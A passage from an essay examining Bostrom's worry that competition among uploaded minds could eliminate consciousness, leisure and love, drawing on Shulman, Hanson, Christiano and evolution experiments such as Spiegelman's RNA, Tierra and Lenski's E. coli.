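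It also does not settle the question of experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with brain activity that researchers call "consciously accessible", meaning that we can describe it, control it and use it in deliberate reasoning. Block has long argued that this kind of access is distinct from phenomenal consciousness. Somebody who thinks experience consists in such access can treat the J-space as evidence that a model has experiences, but somebody who agrees with Block can accept every measurement and conclude nothing about what, if anything, the model feels. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the question for Anthropic's own model in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Both neuroscientists helped to develop the workspace theory, and Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response to the pair's queries.

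Even if experience does come with a workspace, having one could slow an upload down. The human workspace handles very little at a time, which is why we find it hard to follow two conversations at once. Direct links between specialists need more wiring, but they avoid the wait for the workspace. A firm whose work changed every day might find the workspace worth the delay. For work that stayed the same for years, a design without one could well be faster and cheaper to run, much as a practised footballer does better without thinking about her feet.

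## How competition could remove leisure, play and love

Consciousness might survive competition if nothing more efficient can do a conscious mind's work. In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", conscious beings survive but spend nearly all their time on dull, repetitive work that improves some measure of output by a minute fraction.

Suppose Ruth, the insurance assessor, has kept her whole mind. She works eleven hours a day and spends one with her friends. A rival with the same skills and no interest in friends works all twelve. Both pay the same for hardware, so the rival can charge about 8 per cent less for each claim. Ruth can't match that price when wages are close to subsistence, so she will keep her job only if the hour with her friends makes her about 9 per cent more productive during the other eleven.

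### What leisure was for

Bostrom's list of things people enjoy for their own sake includes humour, love, dancing, scientific discovery, parenting and sport. These tastes helped our ancestors in different ways. Sex led to children. Friends shared food with a hunter who came home with nothing, and looked after him when he was ill. Young animals that chase and wrestle are probably practising skills they will need as adults. Art and humour are harder to explain, but the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that they evolved largely because they impressed potential mates.

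An upload might get none of these benefits. It can copy itself without sex, and the copies already have its skills, so they don't need to practise. In hard times it could rely on insurance or its own copies instead of friends. Faithful copies would keep the old tastes at first. But if uploads who care little for company or music do more work on the same hardware, employers will copy them more often, and the tastes will become rare.

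Play and friendship have been useful in the past, but that is weak evidence that they will stay useful once so many of the reasons they were useful are gone. Bostrom doesn't claim that they will stop being useful.

### A worker saved at her best

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way of employing uploads that would leave them very little leisure. People work less well when they are tired, distracted or bored, and they do no work while asleep. An employer could save an upload's state at regular intervals and find the state in which she was most productive. Whenever a short task came up, the employer would start a copy from that state, let it finish the task and then delete it, freeing the hardware for another copy. If the task needed preparation, one copy would study the background first, and the employer would then save that copy and start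 the others from there.

Shulman thinks running one fresh copy after another might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose Ruth's hardware runs all day, and she works for eleven hours at an average of 70 per cent of her best. She does the equivalent of 7.7 hours at her peak. A series of fresh copies on the same hardware would do 24 hours of peak work, about three times as much.

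Workers would still need rest under this system, but only once. Ruth's employer could send her on a two-week holiday, save her on her first morning back, and make a million copies that work for an hour each. Every copy would feel rested and remember the holiday. But the holiday would last 336 hours and the copies would work a million hours in total, so leisure would make up only about one part in 3,000 of the experience. A copy might enjoy its hour and even make a joke, but it could hardly keep up a friendship, because its memories of every conversation would be lost when its employer deleted it.

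Few people today would agree to this, but Shulman thinks that several kinds of person might. Some accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, whether or not the same individual survives. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman admits that this case involves a successor, not a copy who dies while other copies carry on. Even an upload who regarded deletion as death might accept it for a cause, as a soldier does.

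Shulman calls a group of related uploads who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one participant objected that evolution has given people strong defences against working purely for someone else's benefit, and that uploads would inherit them. Another replied that the employer might be the worker's own clan of copies, which would make the sacrifice more like helping close relatives. Shulman adds that even a selfish upload who expects to become two people, and cares equally about both, has a reason to make them care equally about each other.

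Once wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage with even a modest productivity advantage can outbid the others for it. Uploads who depend on wages and refuse to be deleted can then no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily make up most of the population in an unregulated market. They could also improve their members by testing different training methods or simulated drugs on thousands or millions of copies and keeping only those that did best. He expects most changes to the software to leave the subjects impaired or mentally ill, so some uploads might have much worse lives than Bostrom's drudges.

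Shulman also describes how superorganisms could end the competition that produces them. Copies that regularly return to the same saved state keep the same loyalties, so rival powers could trust joint teams of them to inspect each other's territory and enforce a treaty. This could help create a singleton, but such copies could also police a permanent tyranny.

How far this would go depends on how much work can be divided into short tasks. Ruth judges claims partly by remembering claimants, and a copy that exists for an hour loses what it learned unless the employer saves it again. Some jobs might therefore go to uploads who live continuously, get tired and need time off. But an employer who can save and copy workers has a strong incentive to reorganise such jobs into short tasks.

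### Displays that only the fit can afford

In Bostrom's essay, the main reason to hope that play could survive is costly signalling. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that some extravagant traits, such as a peacock's tail, are handicaps that signal an animal's quality because a weak animal could not sustain them. Humans may do something similar when they write songs or give lavish parties.

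Suppose a display wins a contract or an ally worth 100. A fit upload gives up 30 to make the display, while an unfit one would give up 120, perhaps because it would have to neglect urgent work. The fit upload gains 70 overall, but the unfit one would lose 20 and so does not try. Anyone who sees the display can therefore trust it as a sign of fitness. If the display is a piece of music, uploads who make music will do better than equally fit ones who never stop working.

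Bostrom had three doubts about this. The first is that if uploads reproduce by copying, nobody needs to impress a mate. Mates were perhaps the most important audience in our past, but employers, lenders and allies would still want to know whom they were dealing with.

His second doubt is that they might find out more cheaply. If an audit costs 5 and reveals the same information, a fit upload gains 95 by submitting to it, compared with 70 for the music, and so outcompetes the musicians. Audits could be very thorough. Shulman imagines putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the software directly. An upload with trade secrets might prefer to show its quality through a display rather than let a stranger examine its mind, but it could also hire an auditor whom both sides trusted.

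Among online freelancers, the tailored cover letter has already lost much of its value as a display. In April 2023 the website Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a letter tailored to a job advertisement with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications in two fields of work, from before and after the launch. Employers could not see who had used the tool. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the advertisement and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52 per cent. The correlation between a freelancer's reputation score, which depends on past work, and whether the employer got in touch rose by 22 per cent.

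In Bostrom's argument a cheaper audit displaces music, but the letters failed because writing a good one became easy for everybody, as if the display's cost to the unfit had fallen from 120 to 10. Employers then relied more on records that were harder to fake. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used a model of the same website to estimate what would happen if written applications became useless as a guide to ability. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues studied what happened after the launch and found no change in total hiring or wages, though they covered only the first few months.

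Biologists have turned against Zahavi's version of the theory. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous and trace how it nevertheless became the leading explanation of honest signals. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) used a mathematical model in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* to show that an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit it. In the example above, the 120 that an unfit upload would have to pay keeps the display honest, and the 30 that a fit one pays contributes nothing. If the fit could make music for free, the unfit would still lose 20 by imitating them.

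This weakens Bostrom's second doubt, because a display that costs nothing is cheaper than an audit that costs 5. A quick-witted upload might prove its quality by joking with clients while it worked. But Számadó and colleagues also argue that we should expect signals to be efficient, not wasteful. Competition would then favour the shortest joke that still impressed the client, and would not protect a string quartet that took a year to write.

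Bostrom's third doubt is that many displays are worthless in themselves. In *Superintelligence* he gives the example of the potlatch, a ceremony at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs on Canada's Pacific coast destroyed large amounts of their own property. Uploads might prove their wealth by wasting computing time on meaningless calculations, which nobody would enjoy but which would be as reliable a display as music.

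### Whether the best workers would be happy

Ruth's hour with her friends might improve her work enough to make up for the lost time, even if nobody saw her take it. Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi tested a similar idea in *Happiness and Productivity* (2015) by showing some people a comedy clip and then asking them to add up numbers for ten minutes. Making people happier raised their productivity by about 12 per cent, which would more than offset Ruth's lost hour if the effect lasted all day. Play may also help people find new ideas, because they try things they would not try if they had to justify every step.

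Even if leisure makes workers more productive, an employer could keep the benefit without repeating the leisure. If a comedy clip makes Ruth 12 per cent more productive, her employer can show it to her once and start every copy of her from the moment it ends. Play is safer where it is part of the work. If a mathematician finds a solution by toying with a problem for no clear reason, an employer who removed the play would lose the solution too. But this protects play only in work that requires new ideas, and Bostrom's drudges do little work of that kind.

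An employer might not even need the clip. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, that owners could adjust an upload's mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. Owners who want the highest return will give workers whatever mood makes them most productive, so it is a mistake to ask how we would feel if we had to work all the time.

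Bostrom thinks the happiness of most humans is only weak evidence that moderate happiness would be useful to uploads. Most people in international surveys call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which may mean that moderate happiness has been useful to humans nearly everywhere. But he suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular, by giving the impression that they were healthy, well liked and confident of the future. If so, we are more cheerful than our work requires, and an employer who could check a worker's condition directly would have no use for the extra cheerfulness. Joyful workers might also be too fond of creative leaps, and in most jobs a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes might get more done.

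To show how bad this could be, Bostrom describes running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles, when the next break is 49 years away and will also be your death. He also describes healthy uploads working in virtual mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon. Their world might be close to paradise if the most productive state of mind is "joyful eagerness". He doesn't claim to know which case is more likely. The comedy clip experiment slightly favours the happier one, but its participants were free to stop and had not been redesigned for the task.

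Selection might also produce happy workers without anybody adjusting their moods. Some people already love their jobs, and someone who would rather assess claims than do anything else doesn't need supervision or resent overtime. If employers copy such people, most uploads may have the working life they want, and Hanson thinks that even poor people who work most of the time can have good lives. It's less clear that uploads would keep their luxurious surroundings. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion argued that uploads who cared about luxury would lose to others who gave the job their whole attention. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

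Whether a world of delighted drudges would be a disaster depends on what makes a life good. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters should welcome it, and might prefer it to the present, but anyone who values love and friendship for their own sake will think it has lost a great deal, however pleased its inhabitants are. Bostrom notes that such a world might be objectionable even if nobody in it is unhappy, but that moral theories disagree about why. Unlike his uninhabited society, this world would at least contain people who benefited from its wealth.

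### Hagen's objection

Sebastian Hagen, who told SL4 that he might turn himself into an all-work mind soon after uploading, denied that he would be giving up anything important. Wilson quotes his argument at length. Hagen admitted that he was probably biased, since Bostrom's proposals would penalise some of his own possible future selves, but he could not see why humour, love, sport and the rest of Bostrom's list were relevant to the value of human life. He wanted to pursue "whatever has objective moral relevance". He didn't know what that was, so he first wanted to apply more intelligence to finding out, and he argued that protecting leisure would make minds less efficient at solving such problems.

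Wilson asked what else, beyond the list, distinguishes human life from a theorem-proving program running on a PC. This is a good challenge but not a proof, because the list could describe human life perfectly and still leave out whatever makes it valuable. Hagen's position was weaker, though, because he could not name an alternative to it. His plan also departed from the list less than he supposed. Bostrom includes philosophy and scientific discovery among the things that give life meaning, and a mind that spent all its time working out what matters would be doing philosophy. Unlike Bostrom, Hagen valued this work only for its possible results.

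Wilson replied that a less efficient mind merely takes longer, and asked what the hurry was once somebody had dealt with the problem of competition. Under competition, though, the slower mind may not get to finish. He also thought Hagen had confused two changes. A person could stop wanting leisure but keep a human way of experiencing the world, or could replace the kind of mind that has experiences at all. Wilson told Hagen not to consider modifying himself until he understood the difference.

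Hagen's last point was that nobody has the right to call a society morally insignificant if they understand neither the society nor objective morality. Wilson answered that possible futures compete, so people have to choose which to aim for, and that humanity's present will should count in that choice. Hagen's uncertainty could be a reason to keep his capacity for love and play. If he deleted it, he could later go back to a saved copy, but he would first have to recognise the value of love and play with a mind that no longer cared about them.

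Wilson thought Hagen should be free to make the change only if everyone it might affect understood and approved it. This would be an unusual restriction on a single person, since we let people give up their hobbies and friends without asking anyone's permission. But if minds that only work are more productive, Hagen's copies could take most of the work from people who would never have made the same choice.

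## Experiments in which replicators lost functions they did not need

Both of Bostrom's scenarios rely on the assumption that selection won't preserve a trait once it no longer helps its bearers spread. Some evidence about this assumption comes from experiments in which researchers put replicators much simpler than uploads into environments where some of their abilities were no longer useful.

### Spiegelman's shrinking virus

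The best-known of these experiments used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and has genes made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Inside a bacterium, the virus's genes have to provide a protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube with the finished enzyme and the raw materials for copying it. They wanted to know what would happen to the molecules if they only had to multiply as fast as possible.

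The experimenters let the first reaction run for 20 minutes, moved a small amount of the product into a fresh tube, and repeated this for a total of 74 transfers. During the series they cut the time between transfers to five minutes, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer infect bacteria, and by the 74th it had lost 83 per cent of its length. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) gives the original length as 3,600 nucleotides, the units that make up RNA, and the shortened length as 550.

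The enzyme turned raw material into the short RNA 2.6 times as fast as into the original. Each copy needed only 17 per cent as much material, so new copies appeared about 15 times as fast. Shortening alone would have made copying about six times as fast, and Mills and colleagues suggested that the short RNA had also come to work better with the enzyme.

According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. It needed that sequence to be copied. Random fragments of the viral RNA were also short, but the enzyme could not complete copies of them.

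The RNA evolved differently when Levisohn and Spiegelman changed the conditions. They gave it very little of one of its four building blocks, and after 50 transfers they had a variant that multiplied 56 per cent faster in the shortage than an earlier short variant did. The researchers could detect no difference in length between the two. Another line evolved in the presence of a compound that interferes with copying, and its doubling time under those conditions fell from 4.1 minutes to 2.0. Even a molecule whose genes no longer do anything can therefore acquire new abilities that help it multiply.

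### Sotala's argument from the RNA

In 2012, the writer Kaj Sotala used Spiegelman's experiment as a model for the human future. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, he argues that environmental constraints shape organisms, and that when a constraint disappears, the traits it made useful become a burden. People everywhere tell stories, enjoy company and live as distinct individuals because the constraints behind these traits have so far remained, but Sotala thinks technology will remove those constraints.

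Sotala's list of constraints goes beyond Bostrom's two scenarios. We can't yet connect our brains so closely that separate persons disappear, or rewrite our desires so that we are always satisfied. If we could, he expects that some people would, perhaps through a series of small changes that each seemed harmless. Anyone who refused could still lose to those who accepted, as the original RNA lost to its shorter descendants. He considers it inevitable that the dominant minds, or at least replicators, would eventually be very different from anything we would call human.

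Sotala says the RNA shrank from 4,500 nucleotides to 220 in 74 generations, and *Viruses and Evolution* gives a similar final length of 218. Neither final length matches the 1967 experiment. The figure of about 220 may come from later work with the same enzyme, since *Nucleotide sequence of microvariant RNA* (Mills, Kramer and colleagues, 1975) mentions a 220-nucleotide molecule that the enzyme produces without added viral RNA. Sotala's 74 generations were actually 74 transfers. Each transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so the RNA had to double three or four times before the next one to maintain its concentration.

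These mistakes make the case look more dramatic, but correcting them does not damage the argument. A bigger difficulty is that Spiegelman's team supplied the RNA with everything it needed and selected only for speed. Nobody would provide for an upload in this way. Ruth, the insurance assessor, has to do work that clients will pay for, and she probably couldn't assess claims if she deleted 83 per cent of her mind. The experiment supports the prediction that uploads will lose whatever does not help them earn a living, but it does not show which parts of a human mind they would lose.

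Bostrom also set aside futures in which life becomes simpler, as Spiegelman's RNA did. The RNA therefore illustrates the mechanism he describes, but not the kind of future he warns about.

### Relying on a neighbour

In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, uploads delete a faculty because they can rent it from someone else. Something similar happened in Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built to study evolution. Ray started it with a single program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). Tierra's memory had room for 60,000 instructions. The programs took turns using the processor, and random errors changed their code. Once the memory was nearly full, the system began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

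Each program marked the start of its copying routine with one pattern and its own end with another. An error in a single bit could turn the first pattern into the second. The program then measured itself as only 45 instructions long, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, so the offspring could reproduce by using the copying routine of a complete program nearby.

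When conditions favoured small programs, these parasites multiplied faster than their hosts. They could not replace the hosts entirely, because once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died out, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts evolved immunity. Others evolved a way to take over a parasite's share of the processor and use it to copy themselves, and these hosts drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and programs of 27 instructions later evolved to exploit that cooperation.

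A commenter on Sotala's essay remarked that Tierra's programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so they had nothing of value to lose. The parasites in Tierra are still a useful comparison for outsourcing, because they show that most of a population can lose a function that all of it still depends on. If every upload rented the same arithmetic module, arithmetic would survive only in that module. Consciousness might survive in the same way if some necessary task required it, but there could then be very few conscious beings.

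Real RNA can evolve in much the same way. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, used RNA that contained the gene for its own copying enzyme. They put it in tiny water droplets in oil, with the machinery for making proteins from genes, and ran 240 rounds of five hours each. Some of the RNA lost part of the gene and became parasitic on the rest. But three lineages that kept the gene lasted until the end, as did two lineages of parasites. One of the three made an enzyme that could copy all five. The droplets helped protect the gene, because a parasite in a droplet with no host could not be copied.

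*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, which covers an earlier stage of this work, reports that longer parasites also appeared, after 94 rounds. A plausible explanation is that the hosts' enzyme had become more selective, and the longer parasites included a recognition site that the shorter ones lacked.

Bacteria in the wild may also lose functions their neighbours perform. Jeffrey Morris, Richard Lenski and Erik Zinser argued in 2012 that this happens when a function uses up an organism's resources but unavoidably benefits its neighbours too. Their main example was *Prochlorococcus*, a very common ocean bacterium that has no catalase, an enzyme that breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide. It relies on other microbes to remove the peroxide from the surrounding water.

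### Saving energy or falling into disrepair

A replicator can lose a function because losing it saves resources, or because nothing removes the mutations that damage it. Uploads that check their copies for errors would be protected from such mutations, but competition could still favor those that drop a function to save resources.

The microbiologist Lenski started an experiment in 1988 that provides evidence of both kinds of loss. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them glucose. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask. Within 2,000 generations, or about ten months, all 12 had lost the ability to live on ribose, a different sugar.

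Vaughn Cooper and colleagues (2001) isolated seven mutants that could not use ribose and found that each was 1 to 2 per cent fitter in glucose than the bacteria it came from. Deleting the ribose genes from the original ancestor also made it fitter. The loss was therefore an advantage in itself, though it spread faster because the mutation was unusually common, occurring about once in 20,000 cell divisions. The ribose genes are a good example of Bostrom's concern about small disadvantages, because they had been useful in the past and might be useful again, but bacteria in glucose did slightly better without them.

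Other losses in the same populations seem to have come from mutations accumulating in genes the bacteria no longer used. Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx (2014) measured how well the bacteria grew on various foods after 50,000 generations. They found fewer declines than earlier tests had indicated, and on some foods the bacteria had improved. The declines were concentrated in populations with high mutation rates, which suggests that most of the unused genes had decayed and had not been a significant burden. If so, Lenski's bacteria support Bostrom's argument less than a list of their lost abilities would imply, because uploads could prevent this kind of loss.

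The Mexican tetra shows how much energy an unused ability can consume. Some of these fish live in surface rivers and can see, while others live in dark caves and have no eyes as adults. Damian Moran, Rowan Softley and Eric Warrant (2015) measured the energy used by eyes and brain tissue in the fish that can see. They calculated that the eyes and the main visual area of the brain account for 15 per cent of the resting energy use of a one-gram fish and 5 per cent for an 8.5-gram fish. Food is scarce in caves, so a young fish that saved 15 per cent would have a considerable advantage. Moran and his colleagues could estimate how much energy vision uses because they could separate the eyes and visual tissue from the rest of the fish, which nobody knows how to do for consciousness.

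Saving energy may not fully explain why cavefish lost their eyes either. Their embryos begin to grow eyes, which later degenerate. Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and colleagues (2009) found that stronger activity of a gene called *sonic hedgehog* gives cavefish more taste buds and larger jaws but also contributes to the loss of their eyes. Selection for finding food in the dark could therefore have removed the eyes as a side effect. An upload might likewise lose its capacity for friendship through a change that made it better at something else, even if friendship used almost no resources.

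Sotala also says that a fish in a dark cave would lose its sight within a few thousand years at most. Geneticists estimate that Mexican cavefish have lived underground for anywhere from less than 20,000 years to well over 100,000.

### When complexity pays

Tierra's programs could grow as well as shrink, depending on how Ray divided the processor's time. If every program got the same amount, shorter ones could copy themselves sooner. If longer programs got more than their proportional share, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. When each program got time in proportion to its length, most stayed close to the original 80 instructions for a long time, then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800.

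A program can get longer without gaining abilities. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied new abilities directly in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using Avida, a system inspired by Tierra. They began with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but not do any logic. Programs received extra processor time for evolving the ability to perform any of nine logical operations. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, while the most complex, called "equals", multiplied it by 32. To perform "equals", a program must compare two strings of ones and zeros and report where they match.

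In 23 of 50 populations, some programs evolved the ability to perform "equals". When the researchers rewarded only "equals" in another 50 populations, none evolved it. In the 23 populations, "equals" had evolved from simpler functions that had been useful earlier, although no particular one of these was essential.

Complexity increases in Avida, so it is closer than Spiegelman's experiment to what Bostrom had in mind. It gives some support to his claim that greater complexity need not bring greater value, since the programs became more capable only at tasks the researchers had chosen to reward. But none of the experiments included anything like consciousness or leisure. Ribose genes and eyes are valuable mainly for what they do, so losing them is only a model for losing something worth having for its own sake.

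The Avida results also give some reason for optimism about uploads. "Equals" had to evolve from nothing, and did so only when simpler functions were rewarded too. Uploads would start out conscious and capable of enjoyment, so their society would only have to keep those traits. But lineages that lost them would probably be very unlikely to evolve them again. All 12 of Lenski's bacterial populations had citrate in their flasks from the start, but the ability to feed on it in the presence of oxygen took more than 30,000 generations to appear in one population, and the other 11 had not evolved it by then.

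## How fast a more efficient type takes over, and when it does not

Even an advantage of 1 or 2 per cent, like the one Lenski's bacteria gained by losing their ribose genes, can transform a population because it compounds over generations.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose eudaemonic uploads multiply slightly more slowly than their rivals, and the two growth rates differ by d per period. The odds of meeting a eudaemonic upload are the number of them for every rival. After t periods,

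odds = starting odds × e^(−dt)

Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so the formula holds whether the total population is growing, steady or shrinking. If 99 per cent of uploads are eudaemonic at the start, the odds are 99 to 1. With a disadvantage of 1 per cent (d = 0.01), the odds are even after about 460 periods and 1 to 99 after about 919. If a period is a day, eudaemonic uploads lose their majority in about fifteen months and make up 1 per cent of the population after about two and a half years. If a period is a human generation of 25 years, they keep their majority for about 11,500 years.

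A disadvantage a tenth as large takes ten times as long to have the same effect. Starting from a smaller share delays the rivals much less. If they start as one individual in a population of a million, they reach half the population after about 1,380 periods, three times as long as when they start at 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the disadvantage persists. In Tierra it did not, because the parasites did well only while there were enough hosts to copy them. If unconscious uploads relied on conscious ones in a similar way, the odds would eventually stop falling. The disadvantage can also be temporary. In a population that doubles every day, a lineage that takes one day off halves its odds, but they fall no further if it then works as hard as the others.

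### Extinction and a shrinking share

The same d can leave eudaemonic agents outcompeted in either of Bostrom's two senses. They may die out, or they may survive with a shrinking share of the world's population and wealth. If the rivals grow by 2 per cent per period and the eudaemonic agents by 1 per cent, then after 919 periods the eudaemonic agents have multiplied nearly 10,000 times but make up only 1 per cent of the total. They might not feel that they had lost anything. But if there is only enough hardware for a million uploads, the rivals can grow only by displacing them. After about 1,840 periods, or five years if a period is a day, the formula gives less than one eudaemonic upload.

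Bostrom calls even the shrinking share a disaster, because other agents would be using resources that could have supported lives worth living. Suppose a happy community keeps the solar system forever, with one star out of the galaxy's hundred billion or more, while mindless industry takes the rest. Whether this is a disaster depends on how much value increases with the number of happy people. If a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, nearly all the potential value has been lost. Someone who thinks a good future needs only a secure and flourishing community could reasonably call it a success, provided nobody is suffering elsewhere.

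### Hanson's race to the stars

Unclaimed resources in space are the largest prize in this competition. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what would happen if colonists raced to claim them. Hanson wanted to help astronomers decide what signs of alien civilisations to look for.

In the model, a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches "seeds" towards other oases. No seed can travel faster than light, and some hit dust or break down on the way. Technology has stopped improving. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Colonies decide for themselves when to launch and how fast to fly. They differ in what they want, and their descendants tend to want what they did. Hanson also assumes that colonization has gone on long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the front.

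The expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources available for seeds, C is the resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. A lineage can stay at the front only if G is at least 1. Among the strategies that meet this condition, selection favours the one with the highest average speed, counting the time spent growing at each oasis.

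Suppose a colony can launch 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, so that G, the number of surviving seeds, is 10. A rival that launched sooner or flew faster could have only two seeds survive and still multiply while pulling ahead. Another rival could then overtake it in the same way. The process ends when G is exactly 1, so that an average oasis at the front launches only one seed that survives.

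Colonists at the front would also spend a lot of resources on making seeds tougher. If the risk per unit of distance is constant, doubling a seed's ability to penetrate the dust reduces the number needed to its square root. Where colonists would need a trillion plain seeds, they would need only a million of the tougher kind, or a thousand that are twice as tough again. They would therefore be willing to use up to a million times the resources per seed for the first improvement.

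The race to colonize leaves little for anything but speed. A colony grows as fast as it can until its growth begins to slow, then turns its capital into seeds to start new colonies. Colonists who fall behind use up their resources trying to catch up. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Rules against such waste would be hard to enforce at the front. In March 1998, Wei Dai, another subscriber to the Extropians' list, suggested that colonists in the same area could police one another. Hanson replied that if someone got ahead of the wave, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In November, Bostrom (1998) told the same list that the race was incompatible with a singleton because such a race would be "globally wasteful".

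The model does not specify whether the colonists are conscious. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes their lives as hard and without luxury, like those of most wild animals and most humans in history, but thinks they could still find value and happiness in them. He gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

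In 1998 someone on the mailing list suggested that squatters would soon follow the pioneers, which Hanson found plausible but did not model. In the 2008 essay, he argues that a lineage can occasionally leave a few settlers at an oasis and stay competitive at the front for a long time, because the settlers take only a tiny fraction of its resources. Selection would therefore oppose such settlement only weakly. The settlers could then develop the oasis and its abandoned neighbours, turning the region from "dead and empty to lively and full". Their way of life could be almost anything, including a eudaemonic one, since it would depend on the tastes of the colonists who had once led the race to colonize.

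### Racing now and living later

If agents care about the distant future, they can compete as hard as anyone else now and enjoy the results later. Carl Shulman made this objection in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. One would expect the Locusts to win, because the Eudaimonians stop to build cities and have children.

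But the Eudaimonians do not have to stop. They can send out the same probes as the Locusts, with an added instruction to create happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. A probe that can navigate between galaxies and build factories must carry an enormous amount of data, so Shulman supposes that the instruction adds only one part in a billion to it. The data may also be a tiny fraction of the probe's mass, and he guesses that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After a journey of 10 billion light years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a delay of about four days, which would matter less than an unlucky collision with a meteorite.

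Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, applies similar reasoning to competition in general. He rejects the common picture of a future in which selection has eliminated all empathy. Whatever people want for the far future, they have a reason to survive, acquire resources and defend themselves now. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will oppose the expansion of a neighbour who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both plan well, they behave in much the same way, so selection doesn't favour one over the other because of their ultimate aims.

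Christiano thinks history looks different because animals do not plan this far ahead and parents cannot copy their values into their children. Animals that cannot work out that they need descendants must have drives that make them reproduce anyway. Agents that could plan for the long term and make successors who shared their values would not need such drives. Selection would then favour patience, as it does among Blume and Easley's investors. For example, people who care what government will be like in a century use their influence to shape that future government instead of to win victories today.

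Even so, Christiano expects the same process to eventually eliminate preferences about what happens to oneself. If Ruth, the insurance assessor, takes an hour off today to see her friends, she loses work to a rival, but if she wants there to be friendship in a thousand years, she can work through that hour and invest what she earns. In Hanson's race, too, colonists whose preferences survive have what he calls "infinite patience" about investments that keep up with the wave.

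The objection is only that the drudgery need not be permanent. This matters because an irreversible loss is part of the definition of a whimper. But while all the agents are postponing the good life, their world looks exactly like Bostrom's world of drudges, so competition could still be harmful in the meantime.

### Whether the race ends

Postponing enjoyment makes sense only if there will be a time when it is safe to stop waiting. Shulman argues that there will be, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, puts the limit for a traveller at the speed of light at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or roughly 15 billion light years. If there were no limit and unclaimed galaxies went on forever, even a speed penalty of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal, because after a trillion trillion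 light years the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind. With a limit, extra speed becomes worthless as the last reachable galaxies fill up. The Eudaimonians then have no reason to burn their resources, and since the smallest stars shine for trillions of years, most of the time in which they could enjoy those resources is still ahead of them.

The effect of selection before then depends on the number of generations. In Hanson's model, seeds fly to fairly close oases and start again. At ten light years a hop, crossing 15 billion light years would take 1.5 billion generations. A disadvantage of one part in 100 million per generation would then turn odds of 99 to 1 in a type's favour into about 33,000 to 1 against it. Sandberg contrasts this with the scheme in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong. In that scheme, one solar system launches a probe to every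 reachable galaxy, and the probes multiply on arrival and settle every star there. This takes two rounds of launches, so even a disadvantage of 1 per cent per round would lower the same odds only to about 97 to 1. Shulman's one part in a trillion would be negligible on either plan.

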